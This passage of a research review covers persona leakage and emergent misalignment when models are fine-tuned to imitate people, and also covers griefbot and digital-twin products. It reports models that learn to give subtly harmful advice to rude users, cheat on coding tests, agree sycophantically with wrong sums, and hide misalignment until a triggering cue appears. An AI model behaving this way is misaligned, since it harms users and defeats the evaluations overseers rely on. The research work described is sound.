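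Theory also predicts that an unlabelled model will be more consistent within one conversation than across several, and the activations it stores as it writes may be part of the reason. In a preliminary experiment on one conversation, Beckmann and Butlin changed the activations that Qwen 3 32B had stored for its earlier replies but left the text alone. When asked ten times who it was, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" with the original activations and a language model with the edited ones.

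### Emergent misalignment and persona-model collapse

The closest test of destabilisation comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data makes it behave badly on unrelated prompts. The insecure-code example that Beckmann and Butlin use is the best-known case. One explanation is that such training moves the default assistant towards a darker character that the model could already represent. Costa and Vicente (2026) propose in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that it can also damage the model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent.

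They tested three versions each of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models: the original, one fine-tuned on insecure code and one fine-tuned in the same way on secure code. The secure version shows how much of any change comes from fine-tuning on code at all. Another model gave each version's answers to open-ended questions an alignment score out of 100. GPT-4.1 scored 93 originally, 94 after fine-tuning on secure code and 42 after fine-tuning on insecure code.

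Every version then played 100 personas, such as a senior tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora. Each persona rated 30 statements about morality ten times on a scale from 0 to 5, which made 30,000 ratings per version. Costa and Vicente calculated two measures. Susceptibility, S, measures how much the personas differ from one another. It is the standard deviation of the personas' average ratings of a statement, averaged over all the statements. Robustness, R, measures how repeatable a persona's ratings are, and is 1 divided by the average standard deviation of a persona's repeated ratings of the same statement.

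In a hypothetical example, two personas, Mira and Tom, answer the same question repeatedly. Mira answers 2 five times and 3 five times, and Tom always answers 4. Their averages are 2.5 and 4, so S is 0.75. Their standard deviations are 0.5 and 0, which average 0.25, so R is 4. After training, Mira answers 0 five times and 5 five times, and Tom always answers 5. S rises 67% to 1.25, while R falls 80% to 0.8. The personas' average answers are now further apart, but Mira's answers are much less consistent.

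The real results resembled this example. After training on insecure code, S rose by 70% on average and R fell by 75%. Across the four models, R fell by 66% to 88%, so repeated answers became about three to eight times as spread out. These results suggest destabilisation rather than blending, because blending would have made the personas' averages more alike.

| Measure | Original | After secure code | After insecure code |
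|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in repeatability, four models | | −60% | −75% |
| GPT-4o's answers at 0 or 5 | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| GPT-4o's persona-question pairs with ratings at least 4 points apart | 0 of 3,000 | 2 of 3,000 | 109 of 3,000 |
| Change in dimensions used at Qwen3's final layer | | about −3.5% | −10.5% |

Training on harmless, secure code caused most of the loss of repeatability, though the percentages make its effect look larger than it was. When a persona's answers varied after this training, they differed by only one point about two-thirds of the time. Differences of two points or more were much more common after training on insecure code.

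The researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 0.1, which hides small uncertainties. At that setting, a model that gives one rating a 60% probability and another 40% chooses the first 98% of the time. If the probabilities shift to 52% and 48%, it chooses the first only 69% of the time. When two answers are already close, a modest change in the model's preferences can therefore look like a large loss of stability.

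Other tests mostly supported the pattern. On a personality questionnaire, GPT-4o's repeatability fell by 77% after insecure code and 57% after secure code. In two Qwen models, bad advice on medicine, finance or sport lowered repeatability by 38% to 47%, while good medical advice lowered it by 26%. None of the four main models showed a detectable loss of general knowledge, and all three versions of GPT-4o made no mistakes in a simple lookup task with the same answer format. But Qwen3's score for coherent writing fell from 99 to 46 after secure code. Costa and Vicente left DeepSeek-V3.1 out of their main analysis because both kinds of code made it answer most open-ended questions with code. Its repeatability fell by about 35% after either kind, so insecure code did no extra harm in that model.

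To look inside a model, they recorded Qwen3's activations for 1,000 persona prompts and calculated the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. Three components with a variance of 4 each give a ratio of 3. If the variances are 10, 1 and 1, the total is the same but the ratio is only 1.4, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction. Insecure code lowered the ratio at the final layer by 10.5%, about seven percentage points more than secure code did. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between the two was only half a point. With a single training run for each kind of code, this is suggestive evidence from one model.

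Moving every persona by the same amount in a dark direction wouldn't change the ratio, so it can't explain the result. The moral ratings are also evidence against this explanation. When the original models played eight cruel characters, their scores for care and fairness dropped, but the models trained on insecure code kept high scores on both. A shift towards a darker character could still have happened alongside the damage.

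Costa and Vicente trained their models on code, and the personas came only from short descriptions in the prompt, so the study doesn't show that training on several people destabilises any of them. Its most useful result here is the 60% loss after training on secure code, which contained no other target person. If a model trained on Mira and Tom gives less repeatable answers than the original model, fine-tuning alone could therefore be responsible.

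### Before and after training on several people

No published study appears to have measured persona directions before and after training one model on several individuals. The nearest work measures traits, or one kind of character at a time. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) compared activations before and after fine-tuning, and found that examples that shifted activations further along an "evil" direction led to more evil behaviour. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that a misalignment persona occupies several dimensions. In some of its runs, full fine-tuning on insecure code moved the model away from the persona direction. The transfer of traits in *Story Imprinting* suggests that story characters and the assistant have overlapping representations.

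The most relevant evidence on imitating people comes from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), which fine-tuned models on historical personas. The models adopted the right identity in 98.4% of tests. But in Llama 3.3 70B, false claims that people of the persona's era believed moved only 0.05 towards the region where the model represents true statements. In emergently misaligned models, the comparable shift was 0.28. If training on a person mainly changes what the model says, and not what it represents as true, two people's opposite beliefs may not interfere with each other. The experiment didn't test this with two people in one model.

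A direct test would need three models trained from the same base, one on Mira, one on Tom and one on both. Researchers would ask each model the same questions under the relevant speaker labels and average the activations for each person. If Mira's and Tom's averages were closer together in the joint model than in the separate ones, that would indicate blending. If only Mira's average had moved towards Tom's, that would suggest leakage.

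The researchers would also have to recalculate any truth or morality detector in each model. When Kozlowski and colleagues applied detectors built without a persona to their political personas, the ratings of controversial statements shifted with the persona's politics. If the researchers reused a detector from the base model, they could therefore mistake a change in how concepts relate for a change in Mira's views.

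## When a trained-in character changes the default assistant

Fine-tuning a chat model on Mira's and Tom's messages can also change the default assistant. If Mira's terseness carries over, everyone who uses the model without a speaker label gets a terser assistant. In several recent experiments, researchers train an invented character into a model and count how often its habits appear in the assistant. Because the researchers choose the habits, they can tell where each one came from, which is rarely possible with real people's messages.

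### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why characters should affect the assistant at all. During pretraining, a language model learns to simulate the many characters in its training text, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Later training selects one character, the Assistant, and refines it. To predict what an AI product will do, one should therefore ask what that character would do. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) adds that the character is assembled from fragments of many speakers' personas rather than taken from any single one.

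The formal statement in *The persona selection model* treats training examples as evidence. Pretraining gives the model a probability distribution over the personas the assistant might have. An example with input x and output y then raises the probability of personas that would answer x with y, and lowers the probability of the rest. This amounts to Bayes' rule:

P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(persona) × P(y | x, persona)

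The rule that identified Ana from the word "cheers" also applies here, but the evidence comes from the training data rather than the conversation. Suppose a model starts with a 95% probability that the assistant is honest and a 5% probability that it is malicious. Suppose also that an honest assistant would hide a security hole in its code 2% of the time, and a malicious one 40% of the time. A single example of such code then raises the probability of malice to 51%. Real training shifts the probabilities more slowly, but Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment this way. They also cite a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, for instance by saying that the United States has 38 states.

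On this account, if a developer trains a model on Mira's messages in the assistant's turn, with no label, the messages are evidence that the assistant is someone like Mira. The assistant should therefore pick up her opinions along with her lower-case letters. But if the assistant writes a story about Mira because a user asked for one, the story seems to be evidence only that it writes stories on request.

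### Learning from people in stories

*Story Imprinting* tested whether training on such stories leaves the default assistant unchanged. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and the open model Kimi-K2.6 on short synthetic stories in which every character is human. In each training example, a user asks for a story and the assistant writes it. The fine-tuned models then had ordinary conversations, unrelated to stories, with another AI model playing the user.

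In some of the stories for the first experiment, one character insults another who has been giving good advice. The adviser stays calm but starts giving subtly harmful advice. After training on 6,000 stories, 100 of which contained this sabotage, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude, and never when the user stayed polite. When the training stories included no sabotage, the rate with rude users was 0.9%.

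Some of that 16% may come from the assistant dropping its safe advice to placate an angry user, so the researchers ran a stricter test in which the insult had nothing to do with the advice. The user then asked which of two options to choose. One was dangerous because of something the user had mentioned earlier. After training on 100 sabotage stories, GPT-4.1 almost never recommended the dangerous option. After 2,000, it did so in 8% to 64% of cases, depending on the scenario. The habit did transfer, but the stronger evidence for this in GPT-4.1 appeared only when a third of the training stories contained the habit.

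A second experiment traced a preference that no character stated. The stories show someone helping with spreadsheets or comforting a person in distress, and the advice is always good. Only the narration hints at how the helper feels, for example by mentioning fingers that pause over the keyboard. The researchers then had Kimi-K2.6 choose between tasks.

| Training stories | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over comforting films or books |
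|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| No hint of a preference | 43% | 36% |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The stories with no hint are the right baseline because they moved the first figure by seven points on their own. Compared with that baseline, the hints shifted the choice by 23 points in one direction and 27 in the other. The liking for spreadsheets also extended to logic puzzles, which didn't appear in the stories. A leaked trait can therefore affect decisions unlike anything in the training text, and a search for borrowed phrases would miss it there.

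### Bees and crows

The main experiments trained one model on stories about two rival kinds of character. Each training set had 8,000 stories, 4,000 about helpful, polite characters and 4,000 about a contrasting kind, such as dismissive ones. Being told not to do something triggers a different quirk in each kind. The helpful characters start talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. Half the stories of each kind contain the trigger.

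The quirks show which characters influenced the assistant. An assistant would not normally mention bees when a user asks it not to edit a draft, so if it does, the habit almost certainly came from the helpful characters. One quirk might be easier to learn than the other, so the researchers also trained models with the quirks swapped and averaged the results. Suppose the helpful characters' quirk appears 60% of the time when it is bees and 40% when it is crows, while the dismissive characters' quirk appears 15% of the time when it is bees and 5% when it is crows. Bees appear more often for both groups, but averaging removes that advantage and gives 50% for the helpful characters' quirk and 10% for the dismissive characters' quirk.

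The real averages are close to those. Kimi-K2.6 showed the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' quirk in about 10%. The gap was smallest, about 30% against 20%, when the rival was polite but asked for help instead of giving it. *Story Imprinting* calls this the affinity effect, because the assistant picks up more from characters who resemble it.

The model had also learned the dismissive characters' quirk, and it associated each quirk with a kind of person. When the researchers added a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that made the model dismissive, the dismissive characters' quirk became the more common one. In another experiment, the rival character was sarcastic, ended replies in French and answered in lists. As the researchers requested more of these features in the system prompt, the rival's quirk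 generally became more frequent and the helpful character's less so.

The result doesn't depend on assistant training, since it largely held in DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, a pretrained model that the researchers prompted with sample dialogues to act either helpful or dismissive. The transfer was much weaker when they mixed the stories into text resembling pretraining data, so a few such stories in an ordinary training run may have little effect.

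These models had no names or tokens to separate the two kinds of character, so the manner of the conversation served as the cue. This partly worked, but the dismissive characters' quirk still appeared in about one in ten default conversations. It is unknown whether the two kinds also weakened each other, because the published comparisons don't include a model trained on the same helpful stories without the dismissive ones.

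### The effect of a university sweatshirt

Helpful and dismissive characters differ in many ways, so the researchers also tested the effect of a single detail. They wrote stories with a blank for a university's name, then filled it with either an elite university, such as Yale, or a less selective one, such as Middle Tennessee State. The name appeared only on items such as cups and sweatshirts and played no part in the plot. When someone was confused, one group of characters made comparisons to otters and the other to octopuses. GPT-4.1 later made the elite group's type of comparison 49.6% of the time and the other group's 21.7%.

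Opinions transferred in a similar way. In another set of stories, some characters argue for prioritizing future generations and others for helping people alive today. The researchers varied which view the stories associated with elite universities, then asked GPT-4.1 open questions about moral priorities and had it choose between invented charities.

| Training stories | Future-focused answers | Probability of choosing the future-focused charity |
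|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 16.3% |
| Views assigned to universities at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Elite characters favour the future | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Elite characters favour the present | 21.1% | 44.8% |

In both tests, the assistant leaned more towards the future when the elite characters did. But training on the random stories, which include both views and favour neither group, raised the charity figure from 16% to 69%. Training on people who disagree can therefore move the assistant far towards one side for reasons unrelated to who held the view. Someone comparing only the original and final models would have attributed most of that shift to the elite characters.

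*Story Imprinting* suggests that this happens because the model represents the assistant as similar to people from elite universities. The similarity may be incidental, since both come across as experts on many subjects. It would also fit Lu and colleagues' map of roles, which places the assistant beside consultants and reviewers. The researchers doubt the obvious alternative, that the model defers to prestigious sources, because earlier work found that a source's credibility hardly affected which factual claims a model adopted in training.

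### A problem for the selection model

*Story Imprinting* gives two reasons why its results may conflict with the persona selection model. The stories describe other people, so they contain no direct evidence about who the assistant is. Also, presumably almost no one in the pretraining text habitually mentioned bees when told not to do something, so later training had no such persona to select.

The study proposes a simpler mechanism, which doesn't require the model to infer anything about the assistant's character. In this account, the model's internal state just after the trigger reflects the situation, including what sort of person is about to speak. In the stories, the quirk follows that state, so it also follows in a chat that produces a similar enough state.

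A defender of the selection model can reply that its formal statement describes the assistant as a distribution that the context keeps adjusting, not as one coherent persona, so it predicts different quirks under different system prompts. The selection model also allows later training to add things that no pretraining persona could do, such as using a company's format for calling software tools. And Marks and colleagues accept that a language model can learn about the assistant from text in which the assistant doesn't speak. They cite a model that was trained on many statements that an AI called Pangolin responds in German, and then responded in German when told it was Pangolin.

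That example is only partly comparable, because the statements named the AI in question and the stories name strangers. The best reply is probably that the stories changed what the model expects of helpful people in general. If it now expects helpful people to mention bees, it should expect a helpful assistant to do so too. This reply keeps the selection model but weakens it, because the stories would then have altered the characters themselves and not just the choice among them. The reply is also hard to distinguish from the study's own explanation.

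The two accounts may differ about how much AI characters influence the assistant. Marks and colleagues expect the assistant to draw on the AIs in its training text, so they recommend adding stories about admirable ones. In preliminary experiments for *Story Imprinting*, stories about AIs didn't affect the assistant significantly more than stories about humans. If that result holds, a character's helpful manner influences the assistant more than whether the character is an AI.

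### Does a label keep a character in its place?

Training a character only under its own label may not protect the default assistant. OpenAI in effect tried this with ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which had its own system prompt and was trained with a reward that turned out to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere, so the label clearly had an effect. But as mentions rose under the Nerdy prompt during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. GPT-5.5 was never released with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures even more often than its predecessor.

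OpenAI suspects that later training spread the habit by reusing the model's own outputs, and it found many examples with goblins in the data for GPT-5.5. The habit may therefore have reached the default assistant in more than one step.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied containment under controlled conditions. They fine-tuned 120 versions of two small models, each on one of four behaviours and under one of 15 system prompts. The prompts included a plain helpful assistant, an amnesiac, an angel, and one that copied the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. They measured containment as "narrowness", the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts.

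Before any fine-tuning, they also measured how far each prompt moved the model's average activations from those of the default assistant. The effects of training under more distant prompts tended to be better contained, with an average correlation between distance and containment of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. This is the affinity effect again, with system prompts in place of story characters. Zhao and colleagues propose that every persona in a model depends partly on a shared default persona, so training under a prompt close to the default changes the shared part and therefore all the personas.

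How much a trained behaviour spreads beyond its training prompt depends on the behaviour as well as the prompt. Averaged over three prompts, models that learned to mention goblins did so 63.8% of the time under the training prompt and 0.4% elsewhere. For cheating on coding tests, the rates were 78.0% and 27.0%. For agreeing with users' wrong sums, they were 67.1% and 46.1%, although the models may have done some of this before training.

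Earlier training can also weaken containment. Agreement with wrong sums was 20.7 percentage points more common under the training prompt than elsewhere, but this gap shrank to 7.4 points when the model had first learned about goblins with no system prompt, even though the two behaviours are unrelated. In another test, the researchers trained the nerdy persona to respond to ordinary web text as the default assistant would. The gap for cheating then disappeared (from 18.5 points to −0.1), while the gap for goblins fell only from 61.9 to 51.3. A developer who fine-tunes the assistant for some other purpose before training it to imitate Mira may therefore see more leakage than one who starts from the original model.

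### Names and arbitrary codes

In a related test by Zhao and colleagues, the choice of label strongly affected how often a model gave misaligned answers. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, all with the same label, then asked it general questions outside finance. The table shows how often its answers were misaligned. The last column shows the results with an added penalty for changing the default assistant.

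| Label on every training example | With the label | Under other prompts | Under other prompts, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random code | 60.7% | 49.3% | 4.6% |
| A session number | 57.1% | 48.8% | 3.3% |
| A date | 60.8% | 40.3% | 2.1% |
| "You are a homunculus", with a short description | 67.0% | 27.7% | 2.4% |

The codes and numbers hardly contained the behaviour, while the description of an unusual character contained it better. This seems to contradict the earlier evidence from web pages, which suggested that an arbitrary code for Ana should work about as well as her name. The likely reason is that the web pages had many different labels, so a model could use the labels to predict the pages better. When every example has the same label, a model can ignore it and predict the text just as well.

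The penalty supplies the missing contrast. If f₀ is the original model and f the one in training, the developer minimises

−log f(y | label, x) + D(f₀(· | no label, x) ‖ f(· | no label, x)),

where D measures how far the new distribution of replies has moved from the old one. The first term teaches the character under its label, and the second keeps the unlabelled assistant as it was. Mixing in the original model's own unlabelled replies worked about as well in the tests that tried both. In pooled training on Mira and Tom, the two labels already contrast with each other. But nothing in their messages shows the model how to behave with no label, so the developer would have to add ordinary assistant conversations to protect it.

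Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, show that labelling only part of the data can work well. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers, half in Spanish and half in French. Without labels, the model then answered other questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they labelled the Spanish half with an instruction saying that the model always speaks Spanish, the model reliably answered prompts without that instruction in French. Labelling the French half instead led it to answer in Spanish.

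The label has to describe the trait. In a test with insecure code, a prompt that mentioned the hidden errors prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, but a similar prompt that didn't mention them did not. The researchers suggest that a good label makes the training examples less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model as a whole. They also taught a smaller model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these facts kept the trait from spreading only after the model had learned them. For an unknown person such as Mira, a bare name may therefore protect the assistant poorly at the start of training, while a short description of how she writes could help from the first example.

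### Traits that wait for a cue

A trait can remain in a model even when the default assistant shows no sign of it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck. It gave one 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

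Diluting the harmful data did more to hide the misalignment than to remove it. When GPT-4o was trained on 20% insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, which resembled the training data. Further training on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour didn't remove the effect. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models can learn "conditional personas", which appear only with the right cue. If Tom's traits work the same way, the imitation of Mira could pass every general test but start answering as Tom when somebody mentions dogs.

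### How far a trait spreads between topics

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) asked in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* whether such spread follows a rule. They use "persona" to mean a pattern of behaviour, such as giving unsafe or sycophantic advice, and measure how it spreads from one topic to another, with no second speaker involved. For instance, they trained five models on bad medical advice and tested them on home repairs.

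The two rates fell close to a straight line after a probit transformation, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. If Φ⁻¹ stands for that conversion, the relation is

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new topic) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic).

For each pair of topics, roughly the same α and β worked for models of different makes and sizes. Changing the learning rate, training length or adapter rank mostly moved a model along the line. Those settings reduce the spread mainly by weakening the behaviour, so a developer can't rely on a smaller adapter to keep a trait from spreading.

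Training only some layers did change the slope. For the spread of unsafe advice from medicine to home repairs, β was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. If α is −0.5 in both cases, a model that gives unsafe answers to 80% of medical questions has a predicted rate for home repairs of 51% with the early layers and 43% with the late ones. At a medical rate of 20%, the predictions are 15% and 21%, so training the late layers instead of the early ones reduces the spread only once the model has learned the behaviour well.

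For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference, and models were about as sycophantic on new topics as on the one they were trained on. Zhao and colleagues also found that agreement with wrong sums was poorly contained. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* found that a sycophantic character's traits carried over to new topics more strongly than an evil one's. Sycophancy, unlike malice, is close to the assistant's ordinary politeness. That resemblance may explain all three results, but none of these experiments varied it separately.

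### From types to particular people

If leakage depends on resemblance, training a model to imitate people who already sound like the assistant would change the assistant most. Imitating a patient, knowledgeable doctor would then pose a greater risk to the assistant than imitating Voldemort. The geometry of persona directions already suggested that similar personas leak into each other most, and these experiments add evidence from models' behavior.

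However, all the characters here are invented types, not documented individuals. The names, jobs and scenes in *Story Imprinting* change from one story to the next, and only the disposition and its quirk stay the same, so the model almost inevitably learns a rule about a whole kind of person. In a real archive, by contrast, Tom's name, his friends and his dog stay the same for ten years while his mood varies, which may encourage a model to attach his habits to him alone. Resemblance might therefore matter less with real people than with types.

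Habits may also leak more easily than claims about identity. The assistant in *Story Imprinting* generally still described itself as an AI while it talked about bees or sabotaged the user. *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating* reports a similar pattern. When one AI model wrote answers in imitation of another, student models trained on those answers picked up the imitated style, but on average their claims about their identity still leaned towards the model that wrote the answers. By this reasoning, an assistant trained alongside Tom might become chattier well before it claims to own Biscuit. Training scenes written by a chat model, such as those GPT-3.5 produced about Beethoven and Caesar, may likewise pass traces of that model on to the character.

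## Digital-twin and griefbot products

Companies that sell digital twins and griefbots often give a general model a description of each person, some stored memories and sometimes a copy of the person's voice, instead of training a model on that person. The identities in such a product can't interfere with each other in the model's weights, because the model wasn't trained on them. But the imitation can still fail in ways that look like interference.

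### How the products work

Some griefbots only retrieve existing text. The futurist Ray Kurzweil built "Fredbot" to represent his late father. It replies only with exact quotations from letters and other papers his father left, so it may return an unsuitable passage but can't make up a memory. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) contrasts Fredbot with a bot that the engineer Eugenia Kuyda made after her friend Roman died, by training a neural network on his text messages to her.

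Two commercial services work much like Fredbot. HereAfter AI interviews customers while they are alive, and relatives can later ask questions and hear stories in the customer's recorded voice. StoryFile does something similar with recorded video. Project December instead generates new text. It became widely known in 2021, after Joshua Barbeau used it to talk to a simulation of his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier. The service ran on OpenAI's GPT-3 until OpenAI temporarily cut off its access, citing concerns about bots that imitate real people without their consent (Spitale and Germani, 2025, *The Making of Digital Ghosts*). Project December later moved to its own models.

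Many mourners don't use a specialised service. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had talked to simulations of the dead, and 17 had used Doubao, a general chatbot. They typed in memories, habits and favourite phrases, and some added a voice made from old recordings.

| Product | Material | How it answers | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| HereAfter AI | Interviews with the living person | Recorded stories and photos | On the market in 2026 |
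| StoryFile | Video interviews with the living person | Recorded video | On the market in January 2026 |
| Project December | Text that the customer supplies | New text from a language model | Open to customers in 2025 |
| Eternos | Made with the person before death | An interactive "AI version"; training method unclear | On the market in January 2026 |
| Re;memory | A seven-hour filming and interview session | An interactive video likeness; training method unclear | On offer in 2024 |
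| Doubao | The mourner's descriptions, sometimes with voice recordings | A general chatbot playing a part | In use among Li and Lan's interviewees (2026) |

Companies' marketing rarely makes clear whether they train separate weights for each customer. Eternos promises that a customer's "essence" will live on, and Tavus offers "high-fidelity personality replications" based on emails and social media. Either phrase could describe a fine-tuned model or a model given a long prompt. Microsoft's 2021 patent on a chatbot that imitates a particular individual shows that the company had considered the idea, not that it built a product. The number of such services is still growing, according to Marketplace's *Talking with AI ghosts of loved ones* (2026).

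For companies, a lack of data may be a bigger obstacle to fine-tuning than cost. Some Chinese firms charge as little as 20 yuan, about three dollars, for a moving, speaking avatar made from a photo, but fine-tuning a model on one person's messages also cost Shi and colleagues only a few dollars. Shi and colleagues had each person's full message archive, while a mourner may have only a few voice messages and some memories.

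If all customers share a model that was never trained on their data, their identities can't interfere in its weights. Their stored memories can still get mixed up. For example, if Mira creates bots of both her grandmothers in one account and the software retrieves memories without checking whose they are, one bot may describe the other grandmother's wedding as its own. The jumbled histories in *AFA* caused the same kind of confusion. Identities can also interfere in the weights if the company later trains its model on customers' conversations.

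### What mourners noticed

Li and Lan recruited their interviewees on social media, where people were already discussing digital mourning. All had used a bot for at least a month, and some for two years. The interviews lasted 40 minutes to an hour. Most interviewees found the bots comforting, though Li and Lan caution that people recruited online may be unusually open to the technology.

Interviewees complained that replies felt "perfunctory", "disconnected" or "unlike" the person. The bots also got facts wrong, and these errors often reminded people that they were talking to software. But one man excused his simulated uncle's mistakes because the real uncle had been old and might well have forgotten things.

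An invented memory was harder to recognise. One woman showed her simulated grandmother an old photograph. The bot replied that the day had been windy, and that the woman had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. The woman couldn't remember this and wondered whether she had forgotten it or the bot had invented it. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) connects her experience with a paper by the Oxford philosopher Helena Ward, who calls such effects "mnemonic distortion".

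*Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) observed people's first reactions more directly. Sixteen bereaved people, aged 22 to 50, described someone they had lost and then chatted with two simulations for about 20 minutes each. One spoke as the dead person, and the other spoke about that person in the third person. A researcher passed each message to GPT-4 with the participant's description, lightly edited the reply and pasted it into the chat. The conversations were therefore slower than in a real product, at 60 to 90 seconds per reply, and were filtered by a human.

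Participants cared more about how the simulation spoke than whether its facts were right. One man's simulated stepfather had the correct background but used a greeting his real stepfather would never have used, and after that the man couldn't get back into the conversation. A woman said her grandmother would have called her "mija", a Spanish endearment, but wouldn't have used the bot's other Spanish phrases. Another participant found the messages too long and dry, more like email than texting.

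GPT-4 had some information about the grandmother's background and apparently added Spanish phrases that a typical Spanish-speaking grandmother might use. Nobody had trained the model on other participants' grandmothers, so the mistaken phrases must have come from the prompt, the researcher's edits or GPT-4's general training.

One woman found that the third-person simulation, though less personal, resembled her grandmother more closely because her grandmother tended to speak in monologues. The researchers hadn't known about her habit. A good likeness can arise by accident, which is a reason not to judge a method by a few striking replies.

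### How corrections change the imitation

Users also shape these bots by choosing what information to provide and by objecting to some replies. One of Li and Lan's interviewees left out anything she considered a family shame. Another told her simulated father that he had never talked to her that way. More often, people gently interrupted a conversation that felt wrong.

Such corrections can make a bot more accurate but can also make it kinder than the person was. The woman who corrected her simulated father said she was gradually forgetting his stubborn and stern side because she didn't want him to be like that. Li and Lan found that users in general played down the dead person's faults and reinforced their good traits.

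A bot could quickly drift away from the person it imitates even if only one user corrects it. Suppose a father was stern in 30 of every 100 remarks, and his bot starts out the same. His daughter objects to half of the stern remarks and none of the warm ones, and the bot stops making the kind of remark she objects to. Stern remarks then make up 15 of the remaining 85, or about 18%. After a second round of the same corrections, the share is about 10%. Her brother might correct a copy of the original bot in another direction, which would leave the family with two different versions of him.

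A researcher who tested only the final bot might wrongly attribute its warmth to blending with other people or with the default assistant. To find the cause, they would need to save the bot's first version and compare both versions with the father's real messages. Asking the daughter wouldn't be enough, because her memory of him may have changed along with the bot.

### One person in another's bot

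Neither interview study reports a bot that took on the facts or manner of another customer's relative, but neither was designed to find one, and with 42 participants in total they could easily have missed a rare fault. The woman with the scarf could not have told an invented memory from a real one belonging to somebody else's grandmother. Only the company could check, by searching its other customers' files for the story. A researcher could test for the fault by creating two accounts, planting a distinctive false memory in one and seeing whether it appears in the other.

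A model trained on a group chat would be a better place to look, because everyone's messages would be in the same training set. If the developer trains the model to predict only Mira's messages, the other members' messages serve as context, and the model learns to imitate one person. If the developer trains it to predict every line, it learns to imitate the whole group, with names as speaker labels. Training on raw chat logs as plain text teaches the model the whole group unless the developer prevents it.

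The closest published evidence comes from Merrill and Srivastava's models of public officials, which were trained on transcripts of shared meetings and mostly produced lines that didn't identify the speaker. Friends in a group chat probably have more distinctive habits than officials in a meeting, but they also share jokes, quote one another and pick up each other's phrases. A model could therefore give one friend another's expression because that friend really had borrowed it, so a fair test would first have to count how often the friend used it.

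### What a stored persona file reveals

Giving each person a separate file keeps their data from mixing in the weights, but it also gathers that person's traits in one place. *When Agents Learn to Be You* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied "persona skills", files that summarize a person so that an AI agent can imitate or assist them. The researchers simulated 50 users, who each had 50 short conversations with an assistant. Three AI models then turned the conversations into persona files using three methods, and the researchers measured how much of each user's profile the files contained.

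They also measured how much a file helped an agent use the person's typical expressions. If an agent uses 10% of those expressions with no information, 30% with the person's full profile and 20% with the file, the file has closed half of the gap and scores 50%. The table gives results for GPT-5.4 with one of the methods. "Rewritten" means that, before each message entered the conversation, software put it into a neutral style and removed personal details the task didn't need.

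| Type of information | Found in the file: original / rewritten | Expression score: original / rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 19.2% / 2.4% | 22.3% / 3.7% |
| Background | 62.5% / 56.5% | 37.1% / 46.1% |
| Personality | 69.0% / 66.3% | 17.6% / 28.3% |
| Communication style | 92.0% / 67.1% | 87.7% / −1.9% |
| Overall | 66.2% / 51.7% | 31.3% / 9.7% |

The files captured communication style much better than facts such as age or birthplace. Rewriting almost eliminated the imitation of communication style but left most of the personality information. Adding false personal details to the conversations helped less, and with two of the three methods it slightly raised the overall expression score. The researchers also planted a rare habit in the conversations as a watermark, so that the owner could recognise a copied persona. The habit survived in nearly all the files made by two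 methods, but with the third it never appeared in the agent's behaviour.

The simulated users' questions were written to reflect their profiles, so ordinary conversations may reveal less per message. Still, the results suggest that if a service mistakenly attached Tom's file to Mira's twin, the twin might sound like Tom even if it never mentioned Biscuit.

### The dispute over "digital twin"

*Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) argues that companies shouldn't call personalised language models digital twins. In engineering, a digital twin is a model of a physical system, kept up to date by a continuous stream of data. A car's dashboard qualifies if sensors keep updating it, but a perfect, static 3D model of the car doesn't.

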